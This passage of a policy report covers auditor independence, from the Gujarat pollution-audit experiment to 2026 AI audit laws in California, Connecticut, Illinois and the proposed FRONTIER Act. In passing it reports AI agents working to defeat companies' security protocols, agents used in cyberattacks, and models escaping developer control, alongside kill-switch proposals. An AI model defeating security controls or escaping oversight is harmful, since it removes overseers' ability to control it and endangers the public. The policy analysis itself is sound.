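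The code contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, accidents and transport. It told companies what to do but set no limits on how much they could pollute. For example, one rule required continuing reductions in waste, and a company could satisfy it by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result, which no outsider had to verify. One of the association's directors described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to follow the code.

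King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the code worked. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each one was above or below that estimate. They compared the yearly improvement of members with that of other chemical companies.

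They found no evidence that Responsible Care had made its members improve faster. Members improved significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole, according to Lenox's account in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Later research on individual plants also found no benefit. In several of its estimates, members' plants increased their toxicity-weighted air pollution per unit of output by 7–9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting this kind of pollution by about 6% a year.

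King and Lenox also found that companies were more likely to be members if they were large, had well-known names, or had higher emissions than others in their sector. They suggest that a code without sanctions can attract poor performers because it makes them look like everyone else. After an accident, a member could point to the code as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. A member might also make less effort once public pressure eased.

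The evidence that the code drew in dirty companies is mixed. Every company in the association had to adopt the code, so some of the dirtier members may have joined for unrelated reasons, such as lobbying. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left. Members' slower improvement is therefore better evidence that they made too little effort than that the code attracted dirty companies.

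Voluntary financial audits and tax programmes tended to attract well-run companies more than Responsible Care did. They required an examination that a badly run company might fail, while a chemical company had only to join the trade association and assess itself. A voluntary AI scheme with a demanding entry test may likewise recruit mostly the developers that need it least, but without a test, the public can't learn much from a developer's membership.

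The nuclear power industry had a stronger system. King and Lenox report that its association twice gave its assessments to the federal regulator, which then carried out inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. Plant operators therefore knew that a bad report from their association could have serious consequences.

In the 2000s, the chemical association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began requiring outside certification of members' management systems. Members had to show a certifier their procedures and evidence that staff followed them, where a chief executive's signature had once been enough. But a certifier can approve a well-run system at a plant that still pollutes heavily. The company also usually chooses and pays the certifier, an arrangement the Gujarat experiment tested. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, before certification began, so their results apply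 only to the original code.

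## An experiment in Gujarat on who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that hires its own auditor can replace one who reports too many faults. American financial auditors and Italian tax certifiers work under this arrangement, and most proposals for AI audits would keep it. Starting in 2009, four economists and the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India, tested what happens when someone else picks and pays the auditor.

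### How plants bought clean reports

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the system worked. Each plant hired an audit firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator. A plant that filed no report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

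The state had tried to keep the auditors honest. It recertified them every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year and barred a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. It could also decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

Judging by their prices, auditors seemed to be skipping much of the work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study.

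To check the auditors' reports, the researchers sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit. They put 73% of plants just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The engineers found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

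### Four changes to the audits

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and made four changes for the other 233, which they had chosen at random:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. The pool consisted of money raised for the study, so the trial didn't test a levy on the plants.
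3. Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

These changes cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors still understated pollution. At these plants, 39% of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

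In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new audits. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely imposed harsh penalties for small violations, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than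 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold.

The size of the average reduction is less certain than its direction. It depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

### What the trial cannot separate

Every plant in the reformed group got all the changes, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues expect the effect of each change to depend on the others. If auditors had received higher fees without any re-measurement, they could have kept the money and gone on inventing figures. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have helped auditors win business, even with some re-measurement.

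The evidence on paying auditors for accuracy is weaker because the payments began a year after the other changes. When they began, the pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, although something else might also have changed at the start of that year.

The trial shows that some common safeguards were not enough to prevent misreporting. All the auditors, including those who misreported under the old system, had to rotate every three years and could lose their certificates.

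Audits of factories that supply international brands suggest that who pays the auditor matters outside India too. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied what influences auditors who check suppliers against a code of conduct. Their later summary of the research (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021) covers nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when someone on the team had visited before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men. These audits were not randomly assigned, and factories with fewer reported violations may have had fewer violations. But the findings on payment and repeat visits fit what happened in Gujarat, where independent measurements could show which reports were false.

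### Whether a licence would keep AI auditors honest

Outside evaluators of AI models usually sign contracts with the developers they assess. This can create a conflict of interest, as the sponsor of California's new laws on verifiers told Jefferson Public Radio (*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). Many policymakers want to rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to assess developers. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an Institute for Law & AI essay in AI Frontiers, objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own IVO under the leading proposals. An IVO with high standards could then lose business to a more lenient one.

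Credit-rating agencies had this problem even though they held government licences. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate packages of loans. Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a bank could go to a competitor if an agency refused to give a package the top rating. A strict agency would have lost customers at once, while the penalties for leniency were years away and too small to threaten its survival. In a study that Duflo and colleagues cite, Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

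Supporters of licensed verifiers (IVOs) answer that the government would set the safety standards and could withdraw the licence of any IVO that failed to enforce them. The IVO would then lose all its clients, which should matter more to it than keeping any one of them. It would also need a reputation for accuracy, because a certificate would be of little use to courts, customers and investors who didn't trust it. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* adds protections against conflicts of interest and financial dependence. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs, contrasts this model with one in which a developer simply hires an auditor.

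Gujarat's old system had versions of both deterrents. The regulator could remove auditors, and Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Neither deterrent stopped the false reports, partly because nobody routinely re-measured the pollution. A government that licenses IVOs would also need a way to find bad certificates before an accident exposed them.

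The regulator would also have to be willing to act. Scholl argues that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. If only three or four IVOs could assess a frontier developer, the regulator might hesitate to close one for the same reason.

### Whether insurers would do better

AI Frontiers proposes making developers buy liability insurance, which pays people the developer has harmed. An insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own money, whereas an auditor that made the same mistake would usually keep its fee. Insurers would therefore have a reason to demand good controls and to charge careless developers more. But Weil and Arnold (2025) warn that insurance probably won't work without liability, since a company that owes nothing for the harm it causes has little reason to insure against it.

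Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for its accidents. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's monitoring and demands outweigh this effect. He thinks this is most likely for catastrophes that hurt people who aren't the company's customers, because ordinary market pressure does little to prevent those.

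The first difficulty is a lack of data. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) compares AI insurance with cyber insurance. Companies kept most cyberattacks secret, so insurers didn't know how often attacks happened or what they cost. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

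Cyber insurers also struggled to tell which customers had good controls. They relied on long questionnaires and set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so better security often brought no discount. They kept checks light partly because customers who disliked close scrutiny could switch insurers. Requiring insurance could therefore bring back the competition on leniency it was meant to prevent, although a lenient insurer would still have to pay claims.

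Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that every new risk lacks loss data at first. Insurers can test an AI system by attacking it, which is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear power plant. Cyber insurers have also improved, and now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some controls to require. Even a premium based only on a company's size would rise as the company grew, though it wouldn't reward better controls.

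Losses too large for any insurer are a harder problem. Suppose a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and a control that costs $2 million a year would halve that chance. The control would prevent an average of $5 million of damage a year, so it is worth having. But if the insurance policy pays no more than $500 million, the control saves the insurer an average of only $250,000 a year, so the insurer has no financial reason to insist on it.

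Insurers are already wary of much smaller risks. Several, including AIG and WR Berkley, have asked regulators for permission to limit what they pay for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press. Trout acknowledges that OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough cover. Trout (2024) had earlier proposed that the government insure developers against disasters and charge each a fee based on its risk. But he noted that a government couldn't pay for a disaster that threatened humanity's existence either.

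### The nuclear precedent

The American nuclear industry combines insurance with outside checks on its plants. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what operators owe the public after an accident. Owners buy $500 million of private liability insurance for each reactor site, and an industry-wide pool brings the total available to more than $16 billion, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its customers, provides nearly all of the industry's property insurance (Captive International, *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed*, 2024).

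The operators' association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, sends experienced staff from other plants to review each plant. Trout writes that the insurers also use safety ratings, operator accreditation and plant inspections. An operator with poor controls therefore has to satisfy its insurers, its peers and the federal regulator.

The insurers also judged the danger better than the government did. In the 1970s, according to Trout, they expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, while a government report estimated once in every 20,000. With 100 reactors running, the insurers' figure means one incident every four years, and the government's means one every 200. The insurers' estimate turned out to be roughly the right size.

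Trout wants AI developers to form a mutual too. Each would pay according to its risk and gain from preventing accidents at the others. If they refused, the government could require them to buy cover from a joint pool. He would also stop developers from meeting such a requirement through a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. Google and Microsoft already have captives, which put no independent party's money at risk.

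The nuclear model would be difficult to copy. Electricity companies mostly served separate regions, so they had less to lose by letting staff from other plants inspect them, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and keep their methods secret from one another. A reactor also changes much less from year to year than an AI company's models do. The nuclear pool is large but would cover little of the damage in the worst AI scenarios. Trout cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, about a thousand times the size of the pool. If an AI system helped someone start a comparable pandemic, the public would bear most of the cost.

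An AI insurer would still need someone to examine the developer's controls. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that insurers can't tell whether their customers have the controls they claim to have. The think tank recommends licensed verifiers, a database of incidents and a federal backstop for large losses. Insurance could give someone other than the developer a reason to pay for a strict audit.

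### Remedies for AI audits

Several other changes could make AI auditors less dependent on developers.

| Remedy | What it would improve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator assigns the auditor | The developer can't shop for a lenient one | Few auditors are qualified, and the regulator needs the power to impose one |
| Developers pay into a common pool | The auditor's fee doesn't depend on pleasing one client | Developers may press to keep the pool small |
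| Donors pay | The auditor needs no money from developers | Donors may stop giving, and the developer can still refuse access |
| Auditors rotate | The auditor has less time to grow close to the client | Each new team has to learn the company's systems and see its secrets |
| A second team re-checks some of the work | A lenient auditor risks exposure | Many judgements about AI controls have no single correct answer |

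Assigning auditors and pooling their fees have the best evidence behind them, but that evidence covers them only as part of the Gujarat package. Both also need an organisation that can collect the money and make developers accept its choice of auditor. Auditors are also in short supply. Developers now seek help from a handful of small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, most of them nonprofits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). With so few to choose from, a regulator would often have to send the same group back to the same company.

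Philanthropic funding can start sooner because it needs no new law. Donors already support the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched in January to promote outside audits (Fortune (2026)). But an independently funded auditor still needs the developer's permission to do the audit, and may soften its criticism to be invited back.

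Requiring companies to change auditors regularly is easy, but Gujarat's three-year limit did little by itself. Three former SEC chairmen supported such a requirement for audit firms when Congress was considering the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but Congress rejected it. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business, as it would at an AI developer.

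Re-checks would be easiest for controls that leave clear records, such as approvals of access to a model's weights. Judgments, such as whether a safety test was rigorous enough, are harder to re-check because competent experts might disagree. For such cases, Duflo and colleagues point to a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which whoever hires the monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. At an AI developer, a regulator and a few senior staff could plant a harmless fault, such as a safety report with a crucial test missing, and pay the auditor more for finding it.

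## State-approved verifiers in California and Connecticut

In September 2026 California became the first American state to regulate who may audit AI systems, according to Mondaq. The state will approve private verifiers, as supporters of IVOs had proposed, but developers can still choose their own verifier, pay it directly or decline to use one. A developer that is audited can cite the audit in court. Connecticut has created a pilot program with a similar benefit for developers.

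### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on law and AI, developed the underlying idea under the name "regulatory markets". According to AI Frontiers, the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, which AI developers must pay to oversee them. For example, a state might decide that no model may give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. One private regulator might check this by spending a month trying to get such help from each new model, while another monitored how customers used it. The state wouldn't prescribe either method, but it could withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients kept failing to meet the required outcome.

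Supporters argue that legislators understand frontier AI less well than developers do, and that rules written in advance can't keep up with it. In their view, private regulators would be closer to the technology, and competition would push them to improve their methods. But competition rewards only what buyers or the state can observe. A developer can easily compare two verifiers' prices and speed, while a state might need many years to learn which was better at preventing a rare catastrophe.

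The policy writer Dean Ball argues for a version he calls private governance, which he compares to bank supervision. Fathom, the nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs, turned it into a model bill. The bill Fathom sponsored in California replaced Hadfield's obligation with a reward. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be harder to sue.

### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

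The March 2025 version of State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, SB 813, would have rewarded developers with civil immunity for harm caused by a model that an approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The state's Attorney General would have approved the certifiers. A person injured by a certified model could have been left with no claim against its developer, even if the certifier had done a poor job.

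By May 2025 the immunity had become a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A court would have assumed that a certified developer had been careful unless the injured person produced evidence that it hadn't. The presumption would have protected developers much less than immunity, because an injured person already has to prove carelessness in an ordinary negligence case.

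Critics still doubted that private certifiers should have so much influence over court cases. The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* compared the certifiers with credit-rating agencies. In 2025, the Senate's appropriations committee held the bill back.

When the bill returned in January 2026, it no longer included the presumption. A new state commission would approve the verifiers, which the bill now called IVOs. A later version required the commission to write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*. Amendments on 24 August removed both the commission and the two standards. The Senate gave final approval six days later, 37 to 0, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September.

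The bill lost its legal shield first and later its safety standards, which would have given AI auditors some of the criteria they lack.

### What the two California laws require

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to decide which auditors qualify as IVOs. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and stays free of the developer's control. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO over matters such as false statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity.

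California approves only the auditor, and the law creates no certificate for developers. The agency must state prominently on its website that it doesn't endorse any AI system. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and on any changes to its governance or funding, but it doesn't have to report what it found at the companies it audited.

The law defines a covered AI audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs to comply with state law. This probably includes checking whether a frontier developer follows its own safety framework, because another California law, SB 53, has required large frontier developers to write, publish and implement one since the start of 2026. The definition excludes controls that state law doesn't require.

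SB 813 lets the developer pay the IVO at reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result, which rules out a bonus for a favourable report. This rule doesn't stop a developer from hiring someone else after an unfavourable report. The law also doesn't provide for a second team to re-check the IVO's work, like the one the researchers used in Gujarat.

The companion law, AB 1405, covers all auditors who perform these audits, whether or not they become IVOs. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit in California without registering with the agency. Mondaq describes the main duties:

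- An auditor can't take a job if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and can't evaluate its own earlier work.
- An auditor can't assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the developer within the past 12 months.
- The report must give the scope, the results with supporting documents, the audit's limitations and the repairs needed. It must also describe whether the company followed its internal safety standards.
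- The auditor must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer the case to the Attorney General. Accountants licensed in California count as meeting some of the independence and reporting rules. This should help the large accounting firms enter the market, although their knowledge of AI is a weakness.

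The 12-month rule matters because the same few hundred people move between developers and evaluators. But an engineer who designed a developer's monitoring system could still audit it a little over a year after leaving. If the engineer still owned shares in the company, the broader rule on financial interests would have to prevent the audit.

Neither law requires developers to have an audit, and SB 813 says so explicitly. A day after signing the two laws, however, Newsom signed SB 1119, which does require operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

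### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut's AI law, enacted in spring 2026, creates a multiyear pilot. The state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and certification by one gives a company some help in court but not complete protection from liability, according to an AI Frontiers essay. The essay also reported that California's SB 813 had failed, so its account of Connecticut calls for some caution.

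Connecticut kept the certificate that California dropped. A judge who sees a certificate learns that a verifier was satisfied with the company, not only that an audit took place. The certificate also gives the verifier more power and makes a lenient verifier more dangerous to anyone the company injures.

A pilot limits that danger because the state can watch a handful of IVOs closely and change the rules before expanding the scheme. It is less useful for learning how much a certificate helps in court, because serious accidents are rare and lawsuits take years. The pilot could end before a judge rules on any certificate. Connecticut could learn sooner whether the certificates are accurate by having a second team examine some of the same companies.

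Virginia has asked a state commission to study this approach, and a bill in Congress would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs.

### What a court would make of an audit

California's reward for developers is a single sentence in SB 813, which makes an audit that followed a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

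The sentence covers the performance of an audit and doesn't mention whether the company passed. It also doesn't limit the evidence to the developer's side, so a developer could use a favourable report to show that it had been careful, and an injured person could use an unfavourable one to show that the developer knew about a fault and did nothing.

Mondaq describes the phrase's exact meaning as unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Even that may add little to existing law, because American courts have long accepted compliance with industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, though not as proof. A developer with a good audit report could probably have shown it to a jury without SB 813. The law may prevent a dispute over whether the jury can hear about the audit, but it doesn't specify how much weight the jury should give it.

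The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, raised a more basic problem when it opposed the bill in August. The law doesn't specify who formally identifies a standard, by what process, or how a court should decide whether a standard applies to a particular AI system. Until that is settled, a developer can't be sure an audit it buys will qualify.

The value of the reward depends on how likely a lawsuit is, how large the damages would be and how much the audit improves the developer's chances of winning. For example, a developer with a 5% chance each year of facing a $500 million lawsuit, and a 40% chance of losing it without an audit, would pay an average of $10 million a year in damages. The table compares the three forms of protection that SB 813 offered at different times, using invented figures for how much each would help.

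| Effect of the audit or certificate | Chance of losing the case | Average damages per year | Average saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | $10 million | – |
| Immunity (March 2025) | 0% | $0 | $10 million |
| Presumption of reasonable care (May 2025) | 30% | $7.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Relevant evidence (enacted law) | 38% | $9.5 million | $0.5 million |

Brundage and colleagues put the minimum price of a moderately deep audit at $1 million. At that price, the audit would have to cut this developer's chance of losing by four percentage points to be worth buying. If the lawsuit were for $5 billion, a cut of less than half a point would be enough. The reward is therefore worth most to a developer that expects very large claims, but only up to the amount it could pay, since damages beyond that would bankrupt it anyway.

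A bad finding could cancel the benefit. Suppose one audit in ten finds a serious fault that the developer doesn't repair, and the report raises the developer's chance of losing to 60%. If the other nine audits lower the chance to 38%, the average is 40.2%, slightly worse than with no audit. The developer can avoid this by repairing the faults, as the public would want. But a developer that doubts it could repair them in time has a reason to avoid an audit, especially since the auditor must keep the report for ten years.

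The Business Software Alliance also warned that companies might feel they had to buy audits defensively, making a voluntary audit "a de facto expectation". It asked for a clause barring plaintiffs from using the absence of an audit, on its own, to establish negligence. The enacted law doesn't create liability solely because a company failed to comply with a standard, but a plaintiff could still cite the missing audit alongside other evidence.

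If the association is right, the law will attract more developers than its modest reward suggests. In the example, suppose jurors became more suspicious when they learned that the developer had refused an audit, and its chance of losing rose from 40% to 45%. A good audit would then save an average of $1.75 million a year instead of $0.5 million, and most of that saving would come from avoiding the jury's suspicion.

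The association also objected that the state was approving auditors before deciding which uses of AI needed an audit. It wanted IVOs to have a minimum level of experience and recognised accreditation. It preferred international standards, along with risk-management programmes and impact assessments that companies carry out themselves. OpenAI and Microsoft are both members, but the association's letter doesn't show what either company thinks of the law.

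Immunity would have attracted many more developers than the enacted clause, but it would also have weakened their main reason to be careful about anything the certifier missed. A developer with immunity needs to satisfy only the certifier, while one that can still lose in court has to worry about the harm itself, so the audit is useful to it partly for finding faults before they hurt someone. The enacted clause offers a weaker reward, but it is the safer choice while the auditors are untested and have no agreed standards, even if fewer companies volunteer.

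### The Governor's order and the November recommendations

Nine days after signing the two laws, California Governor Newsom moved towards making outside review compulsory. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to use AI products to create biological weapons, as well as AI agents that worked to defeat companies' security protocols. He was now asking for advice on some of the measures in a tougher bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

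SB 813 gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the requirements for IVOs, but the order moves this deadline to 1 May 2027. The order also brings forward the deadline for the auditor registry, though reports conflict on the new date. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives 1 December 2027 for the key work on the registry. Mondaq gives the same date in its list of deadlines but 1 May elsewhere in the article, so December is more likely.

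Newsom also asked state agencies and outside experts to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists the proposals he wanted them to consider:

- frontier developers would have an IVO on site to conduct regular audits and evaluations
- an outside party would verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file under state law
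- frontier models would have an emergency "kill switch", which an IVO would keep testing
- developers would have to report incidents in which they lost control of a model.

The Governor's office released the recommendations on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the recommendations call for the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The Governor's list of main proposals includes ongoing third-party oversight but doesn't mention placing verifiers inside the companies.

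UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into tests, get sufficient access to the models and give regulators their findings without redactions. This would fill two gaps in SB 813, which has no safety standard of its own and doesn't require IVOs to tell the state what they find.

It also comes closer to Hadfield's original idea, in which developers must accept oversight by private bodies. Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on the report.

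CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes a proposal that goes further on independence: the state would consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers hire them. A METR staff member told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers. The report also recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who may know about broken controls and be freer to discuss them than current staff.

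Another proposal would fund a public computing service by adding a surcharge to the fees that developers pay auditors. This would be a small tax on large companies if audits were compulsory, but if they stayed voluntary, it would make audits slightly less attractive to developers, who already have doubtful reasons to buy them.

Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, told CalMatters that the company was encouraged to see progress on issues such as independent evaluation. But his statement doesn't commit Anthropic to compulsory audits or to a state-chosen auditor. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which exists to promote outside audits, urged Newsom to call a special session of the Legislature or use his existing powers, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

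The recommendations have no legal force until the Legislature acts. Legislators return on 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January. Becerra promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". That promise doesn't include compulsory audits. California may soon require outside review, but developers don't know how likely that is.

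The threat of lawsuits is also growing. In the week of the report, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. SB 813 can't help OpenAI because it didn't have the audits, but other developers can now see a case in which evidence of good controls might matter.

A developer that expects compulsory audits has some reason to start early, as small listed companies did when they expected to lose their exemption from financial control audits. It could learn what auditors look for while the findings are still private and it can still choose the scope. But until the agency publishes its criteria in 2027, the developer would have to guess which audit the state will accept. And if California later requires every large developer to be audited, an audit will no longer distinguish a careful company in court.

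## Outside review backed by law in Illinois, Congress and the European Union

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require large frontier developers to have an outside audit every year. California is considering compulsory audits too. A bill in Congress would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers. The European Union offers a voluntary code that helps companies meet duties they have whether or not they sign it.

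Making audits compulsory prevents careless companies from opting out, as they can under voluntary programmes, but it doesn't guarantee that the audits are honest. The plants in Gujarat had to be audited, and many of them bought lenient reports.

### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Hoodline's *Illinois puts big AI on the hot seat* (2026), the act's audit requirement covers frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

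Each of these developers must publish a safety framework, put it into practice and update it every year. The framework must cover the company's assessment of catastrophic risks, its safeguards, cybersecurity and internal governance, and its use of outside evaluators, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It must also cover the risks of using models inside the company.

An independent third party then audits the developer's compliance. The audit will largely check whether the developer followed a framework it wrote itself, so a company that has promised little can pass more easily.

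The company must keep the full audit report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards. It must also publish a redacted version and send copies to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. California's SB 813 has no such reporting requirement.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same two offices within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The audit and reporting requirements could reinforce each other, because an auditor who can read a developer's incident logs can check whether it reported everything it should have. The law has a separate penalty for repeat violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state-level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

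Illinois's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit requirements start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm thinks California, New York and Illinois have effectively set a national standard, because their laws are similar and developers of advanced models will operate in all three states.

The Illinois requirement may also make California's voluntary offer more attractive. A developer that has to pay for an audit in Illinois could hire a California-approved auditor to cover both states' laws. The extra cost would probably be small, so even a slight advantage in a California court could justify it.

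Illinois might not be able to enforce its law as written. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Congress could also override the law, as the FRONTIER Act would have done in its original form.

### Two kinds of review in the FRONTIER Act

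Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would require two kinds of review, depending on the company's size.

| | Large developers | Very large developers |
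|---|---|---|
| Revenue over the past three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over the same period | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Question | Does the company follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and the company's practices good enough? |
| Reviewer | An independent auditor | A licensed IVO |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |

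Very large developers would need both reviews. Together these would cover compliance and adequacy, which most earlier proposals for AI audits treat separately.

The annual auditor would have to assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough power to carry it out. The company would have to provide all the records, systems and staff that the auditor reasonably needs, though it could make the auditor read sensitive material on its premises and restrict note-taking. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee couldn't depend on the audit's result.

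The company's framework would also have to meet minimum requirements set by a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This would limit the advantage of making vague promises, an advantage that Illinois law leaves largely intact.

The IVO would judge whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of behaviour, such as the model helping someone make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh this risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

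This gives verifiers a criterion that SB 813 lacks, but they could apply it very differently. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion and had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The average damage is $10 billion, so an IVO that compared only averages would approve the model. Another might reject it because it considers a 1% chance of such a disaster too high whatever the benefits. The Under Secretary could reduce such differences by setting minimum requirements for assessments.

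### What would happen after a bad report

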